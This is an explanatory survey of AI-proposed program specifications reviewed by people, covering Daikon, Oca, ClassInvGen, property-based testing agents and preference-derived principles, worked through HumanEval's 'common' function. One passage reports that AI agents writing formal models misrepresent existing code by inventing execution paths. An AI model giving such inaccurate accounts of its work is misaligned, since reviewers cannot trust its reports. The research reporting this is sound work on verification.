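# Behavioural specifications proposed by AI and checked by people

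## What is proposed, what is reviewed and what is checked

A specification states what a system should do, precisely enough that the system's behaviour can be checked against it. Programmers have long valued specifications but seldom written them. One remedy is to have software propose them. A tool or a language model analyses examples of the system's behaviour, or a description of the system in ordinary language, and suggests candidate rules that seem to hold. People review the candidates and accept those that express what they want. Other software then checks the system against the accepted rules.

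The idea dates from the late 1990s. In *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (1999) ran short textbook programs on random inputs, recorded the values of the variables and listed the properties that held throughout. For a program that adds up an array, 100 random arrays were enough to recover the textbook's rule that the result equals the sum of the elements. The list also included facts about the test data, such as that no element was below −100. This work led to Daikon, a tool that infers rules from program runs. Language models later provided a second source of candidate rules, because they can start from a description of what a program is for. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, reports that model-written rules caught one in eight of the real bugs in a large collection from Java projects, including some that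 Daikon had missed.

Chechik, Kang and colleagues, in *Specification Engineering*, report on a September 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, the German computer-science centre, where some participants used "specification" more broadly, to mean nearly any software artefact, including code. Under that definition, a program is its own specification and can never violate it, so a reviewer has nothing to check it against.

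### One small function

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI published for testing models that write code. Problem 58 asks for a function named `common`. Its docstring, the description that sits at the top of a Python function, asks for the sorted, unique elements that two lists share. Given `[5, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2]`, the function should return `[2, 3]`. One way to write it:

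```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = set()
    for x in l1:
        if x in l2:
            shared.add(x)
    return sorted(shared)
```

A precondition states what must be true when a function is called. For `common`, a reasonable precondition is that both lists contain only numbers, since Python cannot sort a mixture of numbers and text, but the docstring does not mention this. Docstrings omit preconditions often enough that Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, added explicit ones to the HumanEval problems when they extended the benchmark with more tests.

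A postcondition is a condition that must hold when the function returns. For `common`, the result must contain exactly the values that occur in both lists, without repeats and in ascending order.

An invariant is a property that holds every time a program reaches a given point. For example, whenever `common` reaches the top of its loop, the set `shared` contains only values that occur in both lists. Much of the literature also uses "invariant" to cover preconditions and postconditions, which are properties that hold when a function starts and when it ends.

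A trace is a record of what a system did during one run. For the call above, it might list the two inputs, the contents of `shared` as it grew (empty, then 3, then 2 and 3), and the returned list.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, pair this function with two postconditions that language models wrote. With `ret` standing for the returned list, and with names added for reference, they amount to this:

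```python
# membership rule
all(x in l1 and x in l2 for x in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))

# counting rule
ret == sorted([x for x in l1 if x in l2 and ret.count(x) == 1])
```

The membership rule requires every returned value to occur in both lists, and the returned list to be in order without repeats. The counting rule rejects some correct results, although it looks like a stricter version of the same requirement. For the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the correct result is `[1]`, but the right-hand side of the counting rule gives `[1, 1]` because it keeps both copies of 1 from the first list.

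A specification is sound if it rejects no correct behaviour. It is complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour, and researchers measure completeness by the share of wrong outputs the specification catches. The counting rule is unsound, and it is also incomplete because a function that always returned the empty list would satisfy it. The membership rule is sound, and Kaufman and Murali label it correct, but it is incomplete because the same function would satisfy it. To be complete, it also needs a clause requiring every value that occurs in both lists to appear in the result.

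That omission is easy to make, and even experts can miss it. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for the same task in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The specification had a one-way implication where it needed a two-way one, so the empty list satisfied it. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong".

### Four steps from example to check

First, a tool or a language model infers a specification. Daikon could watch `common` run and propose that its result is always sorted, while a language model could read the docstring and propose the membership rule. Inference also applies to subjects other than programs. Researchers infer rules in temporal logic, a formal language for the order and timing of events, from demonstrations of a task. Rules can also be inferred from people's choices between two answers from an AI system.

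Screening comes next, and software does most of it. The aim is to remove spurious candidates, which fit the observed examples but are not true in general. A screening program can evaluate each candidate on trusted outputs and discard the candidates that fail. How many it removes depends on the examples. The counting rule passes both examples in HumanEval's docstring because neither has a repeated value in its first list. Rejecting the rule requires an input like `[1, 1, 2]`.

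A person then reviews a candidate, judging whether it expresses the intended behaviour. The reviewer may see the formal rule, a plain-language explanation of it, or a question about a concrete case, such as whether `common([1, 2, 2], [2, 2, 3])` should return `[2, 2]`.

The automated check comes last. Lahiri distinguishes three forms by how much they cover. A test compares the system with the rule on a finite number of inputs. A runtime check compares them on every execution in production, so it finds a violation only when one occurs. A proof covers all possible inputs but requires richer specifications and more complex tools. When a check fails, somebody still has to work out whether the code or the rule is wrong.

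A working group at the Dagstuhl seminar settled on much the same division of labour. Chechik and colleagues record that the group wanted language models to generate and explain candidates, and people to understand, validate and choose among them. It strongly rejected using language models for verification itself. One of its concerns was that a single model writing both the code and the specification could bias both in the same way.

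### Two questions inside the word "verify"

A person who claims to have verified a rule may mean that it matches what the system does or that it matches what people want. Software engineers have separate words for a similar distinction. According to GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, Barry Boehm in 1984 defined verification as asking "am I building the product right?" and validation as asking "am I building the right product?"

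Liu and colleagues print a faulty version of `common` that ChatGPT wrote. It finds the elements two lists share and sorts them, but its last line converts the sorted list to a set, which does not preserve order. The code passes HumanEval's original tests because the order happens to come out right on their small inputs, but the order is wrong when both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`.

Suppose a tool infers rules from runs of this faulty version, including the `[6, 8, 1]` case. It can propose that every returned value occurs in both lists and that no value repeats. Both rules are true of the code, and a proof tool could confirm them for every input. But the first tool will discard the rule that the result is sorted, because the `[6, 8, 1]` case contradicts it, and that is the one rule that would have revealed the bug. Without that case, the tool will propose that the result is sorted, which is what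 people want but is false of the code.

Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007) point out in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* that rules inferred from a program's runs reflect its goal, but also its particular implementation and the inputs it received. For example, Daikon analysed a program for managing a stack and reported that no element was ever null, but only because the test suite never put a null on the stack.

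Computers can often check whether a program's behaviour matches a rule, because both the program and the rule are formal objects that they can compare. The comparison sometimes fails, for example when an automatic solver runs out of time, but it can expose mistakes that AI models make. *Specula* (2026) reports that AI agents often misrepresent existing system code when they write formal models of it, by inventing execution paths and oversimplifying concurrency.

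Whether the rule matches what people want is a different question, because what they want may not be written down anywhere. Lahiri gives the example of the request "Find the shared elements from two lists", which leaves open whether a 2 that occurs twice in each list should appear once or twice in the result. In the example, a user settles this by rejecting `[2, 2]`, an answer that analysis of the code could not have supplied. Software testing researchers call this the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues observe in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that where no automatic source of right answers exists, a human has to determine whether the observed behaviour is correct.

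A trusted statement of the requirement can sometimes replace asking a person. HumanEval's docstring contains the word "unique", so nobody needs to ask a person about `[2, 2]`. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) built formal specifications for 500 real issues in Python projects, using the issue description, tests written by people, and a repair already known to be correct. They used panels of language models to look for flaws in each specification, which is close to the role the Dagstuhl group did not want language models to have. Even so, they hold that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches an informal intention.

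The requirement may not exist in full before somebody tries to formalise it. In a talk at Dagstuhl, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed questioned the assumption that written requirements already contain the information a formal specification needs, and described formalisation as a design process that gradually reduces uncertainty. If so, a user who rejects `[2, 2]` may be making that decision for the first time, and might decide differently next week.

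### The case for the arrangement

The simplest argument for having AI propose specifications is that there would usually be none otherwise. Ernst and colleagues wrote in 2007 that formal specifications are rarely available because writing them is tedious and difficult. Judging a proposed rule is easier than writing one in an unfamiliar notation.

The other argument is that a short rule may be easier to review than the code it governs. For `common`, this saves almost no effort, because the function has only six lines and the one-line membership rule takes nearly as much thought to understand. The benefit grows with the length of the code, since a postcondition for a sorting routine is the same length whether the routine has ten lines or a thousand. The postcondition also still applies after somebody rewrites the routine.

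Practitioners interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) described AI-written code as putting growing strain on review. One estimated that reviewing an AI-assisted implementation by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Kleppmann argues that hallucinations do little harm in a proof because the proof checker rejects any invalid step and the model has to try again.

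This is right about proofs, but not about the statements they prove. A proof checker would accept a valid proof that `common` satisfies the membership rule, but it would also accept one for a function that always returns the empty list.

### Where the difficulty moves

Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". The gap is as old as programming, but AI widens it because models produce code faster than people can examine it, and because the code looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests, which makes its errors harder to see. Specifications could close the gap, since models can help to write them and mature tools can check code against them. But the specification itself must also be right, and Lahiri sees "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". Validating specifications therefore becomes "the central bottleneck".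 To limit the demands on the user, Lahiri proposes relying on automated measures of quality as far as possible and asking the user a few well-chosen questions to settle the rest.

This is a research agenda, and Lahiri helped to build several of the systems it cites. The best outside support comes from Ma and colleagues, who gave their 500 issues to Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic. The model resolved 85.0% of them unaided, and an average of 95.1% across three proof systems when given a correct formal specification. Part of that gain came from the specification showing where in the code to look, but agents that received only the location still did 6.9 points worse than agents that received the specification. When the model had to write its own specification first, it did no better than it had unaided. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote from the issue and the code alone passed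 an audit by other language models. Most of the failures were omissions, as in the empty-list problem but at the scale of a whole repository, with the specification defining only part of the required behaviour.

Ma and colleagues place the bottleneck in producing correct specifications, whereas Lahiri places it in recognising them. The two problems are hard to separate in practice, since a model that could reliably recognise its own faulty specification could discard it and write another. *AuXSpec* (2026), on translating programming problems into formal specifications, raises both problems. It calls specification a fundamental barrier to scaling up formally verified code and asks when a generated specification faithfully captures the intended problem. Specification generators have no training signal as easy to obtain as the test results that code generators can learn from.

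The arrangement depends on people being able to tell good proposals from bad ones. Kaufman and Murali describe this assumption as "largely unexamined", and their own experiment with 86 programmers gives reason to doubt it. Even a short rule can mislead a reviewer. The counting rule fits on one line, and its `count(x) == 1` looks like the uniqueness requirement until the reader notices which list it counts. If a reviewer accepts that rule, the checker will eventually flag correct code, which gives someone a reason to re-examine the rule. Accepting the membership rule produces no such warning, because a version of `common` that drops half the shared elements will pass every check.

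## Inferring candidate rules from program runs

Tools that infer rules from program runs start with candidate rules and compare them with what the program did in those runs. Daikon takes its candidates from a fixed list of forms, while newer tools ask a language model to write them.

### How Daikon works

Daikon first adds instructions to a program so that every function writes out the values of its variables when it starts and when it returns. Somebody then runs the program, often on its existing tests. Three runs of `common` might leave this record:

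| Run | `l1` | `l2` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `[5, 3, 2, 8]` | `[3, 2]` | `[2, 3]` |
| 2 | `[4, 1, 9]` | `[9, 4, 7]` | `[4, 9]` |
| 3 | `[7, 1, 7]` | `[7, 6]` | `[7]` |

Next, Daikon fills in its templates, which are rules with blanks, such as "_ is in ascending order", "_ is less than _" or "_ is the reverse of _". Ernst and colleagues based the original list on their experience of programming and specification, and by 2007 it had grown to 75 templates. The blanks can hold recorded variables or quantities that Daikon derives from them, such as a list's length, sum or first element. Daikon tries every template with every combination of variables that fits.

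It starts by assuming that all these candidates are true, and discards each one at the first run that contradicts it. After run 1, the surviving candidates include the rule that the result is the reverse of `l2` and the rule that it has exactly two elements. Run 2 contradicts the rule about reversal, and run 3 contradicts the rule about length. Three of the candidates that survive all the runs are:

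- The result is in ascending order.
- The result is shorter than `l1`.
- No element of the result is below 2.

The docstring specifies ascending order. The other two candidates are spurious, because `common([2], [2])` returns a list as long as `l1` and the lower limit of 2 only describes the test inputs.

Surviving a few runs is weak evidence for a rule, so Daikon estimates how likely the pattern is to arise by chance. Suppose the first element of `l1` has ranged from −10 to 9 and has never been 0. If all 20 values were equally likely, the chance of missing 0 in *s* runs would be (1 − 1/20)^*s*. After three runs that is 86%, so Daikon leaves out the rule that the element is never 0. It would take 90 runs to get below 1%, the limit Ernst and colleagues used in their demonstrations. They recommended a much stricter limit for real use, because a tool that checks millions of candidates at 1%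 may report thousands of spurious ones. Passing this test means only that the pattern in the recorded values is unlikely to be an accident, not that the rule is likely to hold for other inputs.

Finally, Daikon removes rules that other rules imply. This shortens the output, but it can remove a true rule because a false one implies it. For example, the result of `common` is never longer than `l1`. After the three runs above, Daikon would omit that rule because it follows from the false rule that the result is always *shorter* than `l1`. A fourth run, `common([2], [2])`, would disprove the false rule, and Daikon would then report the true one.

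Daikon cannot propose a rule that has no template. The templates published in 2001 include one for a number occurring in a list, so Daikon could propose that the first element of the result occurs in `l1`. But none of them states that every element of one list occurs in another, which the membership rule needs. Users can add templates, but they have to know in advance what kind of rule they are looking for.

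Even simple rules can be useful to a programmer. Ernst and colleagues gave Daikon's output for an undocumented 563-line C program to two programmers adding a feature to it. The programmers believed that one loop always ran at least once. One of Daikon's rules allowed for the case where it did not, so they looked up the runs responsible and found that the program sometimes wrote past the end of an array. The program came with 5,542 test cases, but apparently nobody had noticed the bug. Ernst and colleagues acknowledge that the two programmers could have learned everything they did by reading the code carefully, but the list of rules gave them somewhere to start.

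### Rules about the order of calls

Daikon's rules describe values at one point in a program. Many mistakes are in the order of operations, such as reading from a file after closing it. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) showed how to infer rules about order from traces of calls.

Their example is a network server. It calls `socket` to create a socket, the operating system's handle for a connection, then `bind` and `listen` to prepare it. It calls `accept` for each client, which returns a new socket for that client. The server reads from and writes to the new socket, then closes it. When there are no more clients, it closes the original socket.

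The tool records every call with its arguments and return value. In the sample trace, `socket` returns 7, `accept` takes 7 and returns 8, and the reads and writes that follow use 8. The tool uses these numbers to work out which calls depend on which. An expert must first specify, once for each library, which arguments matter for this.

The tool then cuts the trace into short scenarios. The user picks a call of interest, such as `accept`, and the tool gathers the calls connected with each occurrence, up to a set number before and after it. It replaces the socket numbers with standard names, so that a client on socket 8 and a client on socket 10 look alike.

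A learning program turns the scenarios into an automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a call. The automaton permits a sequence of calls if a path from start to finish has those calls in that order. The learner begins with a tree of all the scenarios and merges states that are likely to lead to the same next few calls. Merging creates loops, so the automaton permits any number of reads and writes even though the traces contain only a few. Another program estimates how likely a scenario is to use each arrow and removes the arrows that are unlikely to be used, and then an expert inspects the remaining automaton.

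The server in the example has a bug that leaves the original socket open on one early exit. Runs that never take that exit still follow the correct order, so the tool can learn the rule from the faulty program. A checker that examines every path through the code can then use the rule to find the bug.

This works only if common behaviour is usually correct. Daikon drops a rule after a single contradiction, so one run of the faulty `common` eliminated the rule about sorting. The tool for call orders treats rare behaviour as noise, so it can tolerate a few bad runs but may also discard a legitimate order that programs seldom use.

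Ammons and colleagues had the opposite problem, because bad runs were too common. They studied programs for the X11 windowing system and a written rule about copying and pasting, which requires a program that takes ownership of the selected text to pass on the time of the event that prompted it. The tool could not find the rule when they trained it on all the traces together, because several of the programs broke the rule.

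They then took 16 programs one at a time. An expert approved an automaton based on the first program, the tool compared each new trace with the current automaton, and the expert inspected those that did not fit. The final automaton had six states and nine arrows and closely matched the written rule. Five programs violated it. Two of them had bugs, and the other three used the selection for a purpose that the written rule had omitted. This saved only a modest amount of labour, since the expert still had to inspect 12 of the 16 traces.

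E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no procedure can reliably learn this class of rules from correct examples alone. Any finite set of examples fits both a broad rule and a narrow one that permits only those examples. Ammons and colleagues use frequencies to choose between such rules, without a guarantee of choosing well. Examples of forbidden behaviour would help. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026), which infers temporal-logic rules and the operations that transform a program's data, illustrates its method with two positive traces and two negative ones.

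### Candidates written by a language model

*Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) keeps Daikon's way of testing candidates but replaces the templates with a language model. The paper's tool, Oca, works on Java programs. Oca prompts OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini for up to five candidates for the start and the end of each method (Java's term for a function). A candidate can be any Java expression that is either true or false, so it can call the program's own methods.

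The prompt contains one or two worked examples, the method's code, the variables available at that point, and an outline of the surrounding class with its documentation, fields and method signatures. Arvan and colleagues chose this design by testing six styles of prompt and then six kinds of context on six large projects, and keeping whatever produced the most surviving candidates. Worked examples raised the total from 17,643 to 19,273, and the class outline raised it to 20,518, but adding documentation for every type in the method's signature lowered it to 18,417. These totals include trivial rules as well as useful ones, so Arvan and colleagues also read the candidates for ten methods. The class outline had led to more informative rules for most of those methods.

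Many of the candidates are unusable. A simple filter rejects those that do not parse, are true by their form alone, refer to unavailable variables or use risky constructs such as a command to exit the program. The Java compiler rejects others. Oca inserts the remaining candidates into the program and runs the project's tests, with three possible outcomes:

- A candidate has *held* if Oca evaluated it at least once and it was never false.
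- It is *falsified* if it was false or caused an error even once.
- It is *never executed* if no test reached it, so there is no evidence for or against it.

Arvan and colleagues illustrate this with a `convert` method from Spring, a Java framework. The method receives a collection, the collection's type and a target type. If the collection's type already fits the target, the method returns the collection unchanged. If not, it takes the first element and converts that, or returns null if the collection is empty. Early prompts produced poor candidates for this method, and each kind meets a different fate:

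| Candidate | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| The source type fits the target type, or it does not | The filter rejects it, because it is always true |
| `firstElement != null`, at the start of the method | The filter rejects it, because that variable does not exist yet |
| `source.size() > 0` | The compiler rejects it, because the code declares `source` only as a general object |
| `result == source` | Any test that converts a first element into something else falsifies it |
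| `source` is null or is an object | It holds, but only repeats the declared type |

With the final prompt, Oca reported this rule:

```java
!sourceType.isAssignableTo(targetType) || result == source
```

In words, either the source type does not fit the target type, or the result is the source itself. Daikon reported only that the method leaves one of its object's fields unchanged. Oca's rule is true on every path through the method and describes part of the method's purpose. It also restates a line of code that was in the prompt. If that line had been a mistake, the model could have proposed the same rule, and every run would have satisfied it.

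Running arbitrary expressions inside a program can disturb it. Daikon avoids this by testing its candidates afterwards on recorded values, but Oca's candidates may depend on any part of the program's state, so Oca has to evaluate them while the program runs. For example, a candidate that calls a method to remove the next item from a queue would shorten the queue each time Oca evaluated it.

Existing tools can prove that an expression has no side effects, but they reject too many harmless expressions. Oca relies on the project's tests instead. When a previously passing test fails, Oca reruns the program with different subsets of the candidates until it isolates a small group that causes the failure, then disables that group. It cannot detect a side effect that doesn't make a test fail.

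A candidate may also call a method that contains candidates of its own, which would then be evaluated on inputs that the program never produced. Oca prevents this by evaluating only one candidate at a time in each thread. This also stops two candidates from triggering each other forever. If a run stalls anyway, Oca stops it, disables the candidate it was evaluating and starts again with twice the time limit, up to a maximum.

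### What the language model adds

Across 11 projects, an average of 28% of Oca's candidate rules that held call a method belonging to the project, with figures ranging from 2% in one project to 44% in another. An average of 5% relate more than three variables. Daikon's templates cannot express either kind of rule, so these percentages show that Oca can express rules that Daikon cannot, but not that those rules are useful. Other evidence on their value includes a hand-checked sample in which 18% of Oca's rules were spurious, compared with 76% of Daikon's.

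Daikon reported about 1.1 million rules for the 11 projects and Oca about 54,000, both too many for a reviewer to read in full. The totals are not directly comparable, because Oca's depends on how many candidates it requests for each method.

Arvan and colleagues also tested whether the rules could reveal bugs. They used 25 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, each with a faulty version, a repaired version and tests that reveal the bug. Each tool inferred rules from the faulty version without seeing the revealing tests. A tool counted as exposing a bug if the revealing tests contradicted one of its rules and that rule held in all the tests of the repaired version. Oca exposed 9 bugs and Daikon exposed 4.

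Simple rules were enough to expose some of these bugs. One was in a method that sums squared errors, for which both tools had proposed that the result is never negative. The faulty version broke this rule when rounding produced a result of about −7 × 10⁻¹⁵.

The sample is too small to show that Oca is better at exposing bugs. Five of the nine bugs Oca exposed came from a single project. In the other four projects, Oca exposed four bugs and Daikon three, and in one of those, a mathematics library, Daikon exposed two and Oca one. Based on the published counts, the tools had at most three bugs in common. If they had three, Oca alone exposed six and Daikon alone exposed one. Two equally good tools would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight, and more often if they had fewer bugs in common.

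The sample is small mainly because Daikon was hard to run. Arvan and colleagues tried 16 projects, but Daikon's tracing exceeded a 72-hour limit on ten and crashed on another. The comparison therefore covers only projects where Daikon worked, which, if anything, favours Daikon.

*SemLoc* (2026) provides a larger comparison on a related task, which is to locate the faulty line in each of 809 programs. Rules from language models, about three per program, ranked the faulty line first in 32.2% of the programs, compared with 3.8% for Daikon's rules, 78 per program. Adding Daikon's rules to those from the models made the ranking worse. In 451 programs, the failing tests violated none of Daikon's rules. The comparison left out all rules that refer to earlier values, which put Daikon at some disadvantage, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

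Oca also used less time and disk space overall, taking 566 minutes and 27 GB for the 11 projects, compared with 2,817 minutes and 827 GB for Daikon, which writes its traces to disk. Oca's language-model calls cost about $55. However, Daikon was faster on four projects, and a single project accounts for more than half of its total time. These totals exclude Daikon's failed attempts, one of which filled 2.3 terabytes.

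### When the model writes the tests too

Oca can falsify a candidate only if the project's tests happen to contradict it. *ClassInvGen* (Sun, Agashe and colleagues, 2025) has the language model write tests as well as rules. It works on C++ classes, which bundle data with the functions that operate on it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reads the class and proposes rules that should hold before and after every public function. For a self-balancing tree, one such rule is that the two branches below any node differ in height by at most one. Checking this means visiting every node, so the model writes a short function to do it.

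The model's tests call the class's functions in various orders without stating what the results should be, because they are only meant to rule out false candidates. The tool keeps the set of tests that reaches the most lines of code. When a candidate fails, the model receives the error messages and has up to three attempts to repair it.

On nine standard data structures, 77% of the model's unfiltered candidates passed a separate set of tests that the model had not seen. After filtering, all the remaining candidates passed. Sun and colleagues then created faulty versions of the code by making small changes to it. The existing tests missed 1,057 of these versions, and the inferred rules caught 118 of those, or 11%. The researchers had corrected several bugs in the data structures before the experiment, which matters because the method, like Daikon, assumes the code is correct.

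An author of Z3, a widely used automatic solver, also judged 56 candidates for one of its larger classes. Eleven were distinct, correct and useful, but the developers had already written two of these, so about one candidate in six was a useful new rule. Another 21 were correct but of little or no use, two were wrong, and the rest were repeats.

Symbolic execution, like testing, can challenge a candidate rule. It runs a function on symbols instead of particular values and looks for inputs that break the rule. *SpecPylot* (2026) uses it on Python functions, and the model revises the rule in response to the results. Other tools send candidates to a proof tool and alter the ones that fail.

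### When the program is wrong and the rule is right

Daikon, Oca and ClassInvGen discard a rule when the program contradicts it. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) treats the contradiction as a possible bug. In property-based testing, a programmer normally states a rule and a tool generates many inputs to try to break it. Here an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 writes the rules, using only those it finds support for in the code, its documentation or the way other code uses it. When a test fails, the agent decides whether the rule or the program is at fault.

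The agent produced 984 bug reports on 100 Python packages, at an average cost of $5.56 each. One report described a function in NumPy, the standard numerical library, that sometimes returned negative random numbers when it should return only non-negative ones. NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix. Two of the researchers examined 50 reports drawn at random from the top 80% as scored by the model. They judged 56% to be real bugs and 32% to be worth reporting. Before discussing the reports, they agreed only weakly, at 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

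Some of the agent's errors came from misreading the programmer's intention. The web library `requests` has a class, `LookupDict`, that extends Python's built-in dictionary. The agent tested whether it behaves like a dictionary and reported that it does not, but a maintainer had already explained, in reply to an earlier complaint, that it was never meant to.

A requirements document can supply some of the missing intention. In *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had an agent write rules from such a document before looking at the code, then use the code to find inputs that might break those rules. They compared this agent with one that saw only the code, testing both on 25 applications that AI agents had built from requirements documents. The two agents found 169 likely bugs in total. Both found 70 of these, only the agent with the document found 56, and only the agent without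 it found 43.

Among the bugs that only one agent found, those from the document were more often wrong calculations or records in a state they should never have reached, while those from the code more often involved malformed or extreme inputs. A language model decided which failures counted as bugs, and people checked only 25 of them. The two agents also had different prompts and procedures, so the document may not explain the whole difference. The agent's plain-language list of rules may be more useful to a reviewer, who can compare it with the requirements without reading the code or the tests.

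## Inferring written rules from puzzles, preferences and demonstrations

Rules can also come from examples other than program runs, such as solved puzzles, people's choices between two answers, or recordings of a robot performing a task. Many of these rules are in ordinary language. A person or a model has to interpret "prefer the more polite answer" before anyone can test it, while a computer can evaluate `ret == sorted(ret)` directly.

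### Guessing the rule behind a puzzle

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to find a small coloured shape and draw two copies of it side by side.

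Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothesis Search*, gave 100 of these puzzles to GPT-4, which wrote 64 guesses at each puzzle's rule in ordinary language. To test a guess, GPT-4 turned it into eight Python programs and had up to three rounds to revise any that failed on the given pairs. This could cost $1.50 per guess, so the researchers first narrowed down the 64. In one version, GPT-4 condensed them into eight. In another, a person read all 64 and picked a correct one, if there was one.

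| Method | Puzzles solved, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers directly | 17 |
| GPT-4 writes programs without guessing a rule first | 23 |
| GPT-4 condenses its own guesses | 30 |
| A person picks from GPT-4's guesses | 33 |
| People write the rules themselves | 45 |

When a person chose among GPT-4's guesses, only three more puzzles were solved than when GPT-4 condensed the guesses itself. The person had a correct guess to choose for just 49 puzzles, and for 16 of those GPT-4 failed to turn the chosen guess into a working program. The experiment cannot measure how often people choose wrongly, because the annotators themselves judged which guesses were correct.

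Running the programs on the given pairs screened out wrong ones very effectively. All but one of the programs that reproduced every given pair also solved the new grid. The two examples in the docstring of `common` were a much weaker screen, since the counting rule passed both. This is probably because an ARC rule must get every cell of a grid right, so a wrong rule seldom succeeds by luck, whereas a postcondition only has to be true, and a wrong one can easily be true for two examples.

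Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, let GPT-4 revise the rules it proposed. In one puzzle, a hidden rule turns a list of numbers into a single number. "Select the smallest item" fits the first two examples but not the third, while "select the first item" fits all three. Their software scored each proposed rule by the share of examples it fit, then returned the best rule to the model with the examples that rule got wrong. They counted a puzzle as solved only if the final rule was right on every unseen example. GPT-4 solved 42.4% of one set of list puzzles with one proposal and no revision, and 61.2% with five proposals a round and up to three rounds.

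In these tests, ordinary software applied the rules. When GPT-4 had to apply its own rules, its accuracy fell on all four puzzle sets. On one, where the rules formed a small grammar for translating invented commands, it fell from over 80% to almost zero. Wang and colleagues also found that rules written by people helped GPT-4 little when it had to apply them without a program. It solved 19 of the 100 ARC puzzles with these rules and 17 with no rule.

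Models have improved greatly since 2023, so these success rates are out of date. Even then, the rates depended heavily on the model. *An Incomplete Loop* (2024) found that on one puzzle set, most models other than GPT-4 Turbo tended to propose inaccurate rules. Research from 2026 uses models to infer rules from people's preferences, where there is no answer key and a language model usually has to apply the rule as well as propose it.

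### From choices to principles

AI developers often train and rank language models by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. The resulting data records what people chose but not why. Inverse Constitutional AI, which Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, tries to recover the reasons as a short list of principles. It reverses Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges answers by principles that people have written. It has five steps:

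1. **Propose.** A language model sees a pair of answers with the preferred one marked, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for many pairs.
2. **Cluster.** Another model converts each principle into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that principles with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software groups those that lie close together.
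3. **Deduplicate.** The software keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. **Test.** A language model rereads the pairs and decides, for each principle, which answer it favours or whether it is irrelevant. The software compares these votes with people's choices.
5. **Filter.** The software discards principles that do not help to reproduce the choices, or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps those at the top.

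Testing and filtering matter most. When Findeis and colleagues left out those two steps, performance fell on every dataset they tried.

To test whether a finished list of principles explains people's choices, the researchers gave it to a language model acting as a judge and counted how often the judge picked the same answers as people on new pairs. A high score can be misleading, because language models already share many human preferences. On AlpacaEval, a set of human judgments about answers to instructions, a GPT-4o judge with the principles did about as well as one simply told to pick the better answer. The researchers therefore also reversed every label, so that the principles had to describe the opposite of people's choices. The judge agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without principles and 66% with principles inferred from 65 reversed pairs, so the list did carry information.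 But GPT-3.5, an older model, did no better than guessing when given the same list.

### Coverage and accuracy

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measure each principle's coverage and accuracy. Coverage is the share of comparisons to which the principle applies, and accuracy is the share of those on which it favours the answer people chose. Suppose people have compared six pairs of answers, A and B, and a model has applied three principles to them. A dash means the principle does not apply.

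| Comparison | People chose | "Uses a numbered list" | "Is shorter" | "Gives an example" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A |
| 2 | B | B | B | – |
| 3 | A | – | A | B |
| 4 | B | – | A | B |
| 5 | A | A | A | A |
| 6 | B | – | B | A |

The principle about lists applies to three of the six comparisons and is right in all three, so its coverage is 50% and its accuracy is 100%. The principle about length applies to all six and is right in four, for 100% coverage and 67% accuracy. The principle about examples applies to five and is right in three, for 83% coverage and 60% accuracy.

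The list principle looks best, but three comparisons support it as weakly as three runs support a Daikon rule. In one run by Clifford and colleagues, the selected principles averaged 88% accuracy on the comparisons used to find them and 59% on new ones, so most of their apparent accuracy was luck. At least half of those principles applied to no more than 0.4% of the original comparisons.

### How much a list of principles explains

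The full experiment used three datasets: AlpacaEval; Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from users of a public website; and PRISM, which collects judgments about conversations on values and controversial subjects. Clifford and colleagues ran each dataset with six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3.1 and the newer GPT-5.4-mini, making 18 combinations. For each combination, they selected 30 principles that together reproduced people's choices well, then tested them on comparisons they had held back.

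They turned the principles into decisions in several ways. In one, a model judge read the whole list and both answers, then picked an answer. In another, a majority vote, they counted the separate votes of the 30 principles, as in the table above, and picked the answer with more votes.

A refined method for finding principles tries each candidate on up to 100 comparisons and drops those that seldom apply or do little better than chance. The model rewrites borderline candidates after seeing cases where they succeeded and failed. The original method produced principles such as favouring "more specific hashtags", whereas a typical refined principle favours concrete details except when the prompt asks for brevity.

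| Average over the experiment | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices that the model judge reproduced | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Held-out choices that the majority vote reproduced | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Comparisons on which judge and majority vote agreed | 73.4% | 78.4% |
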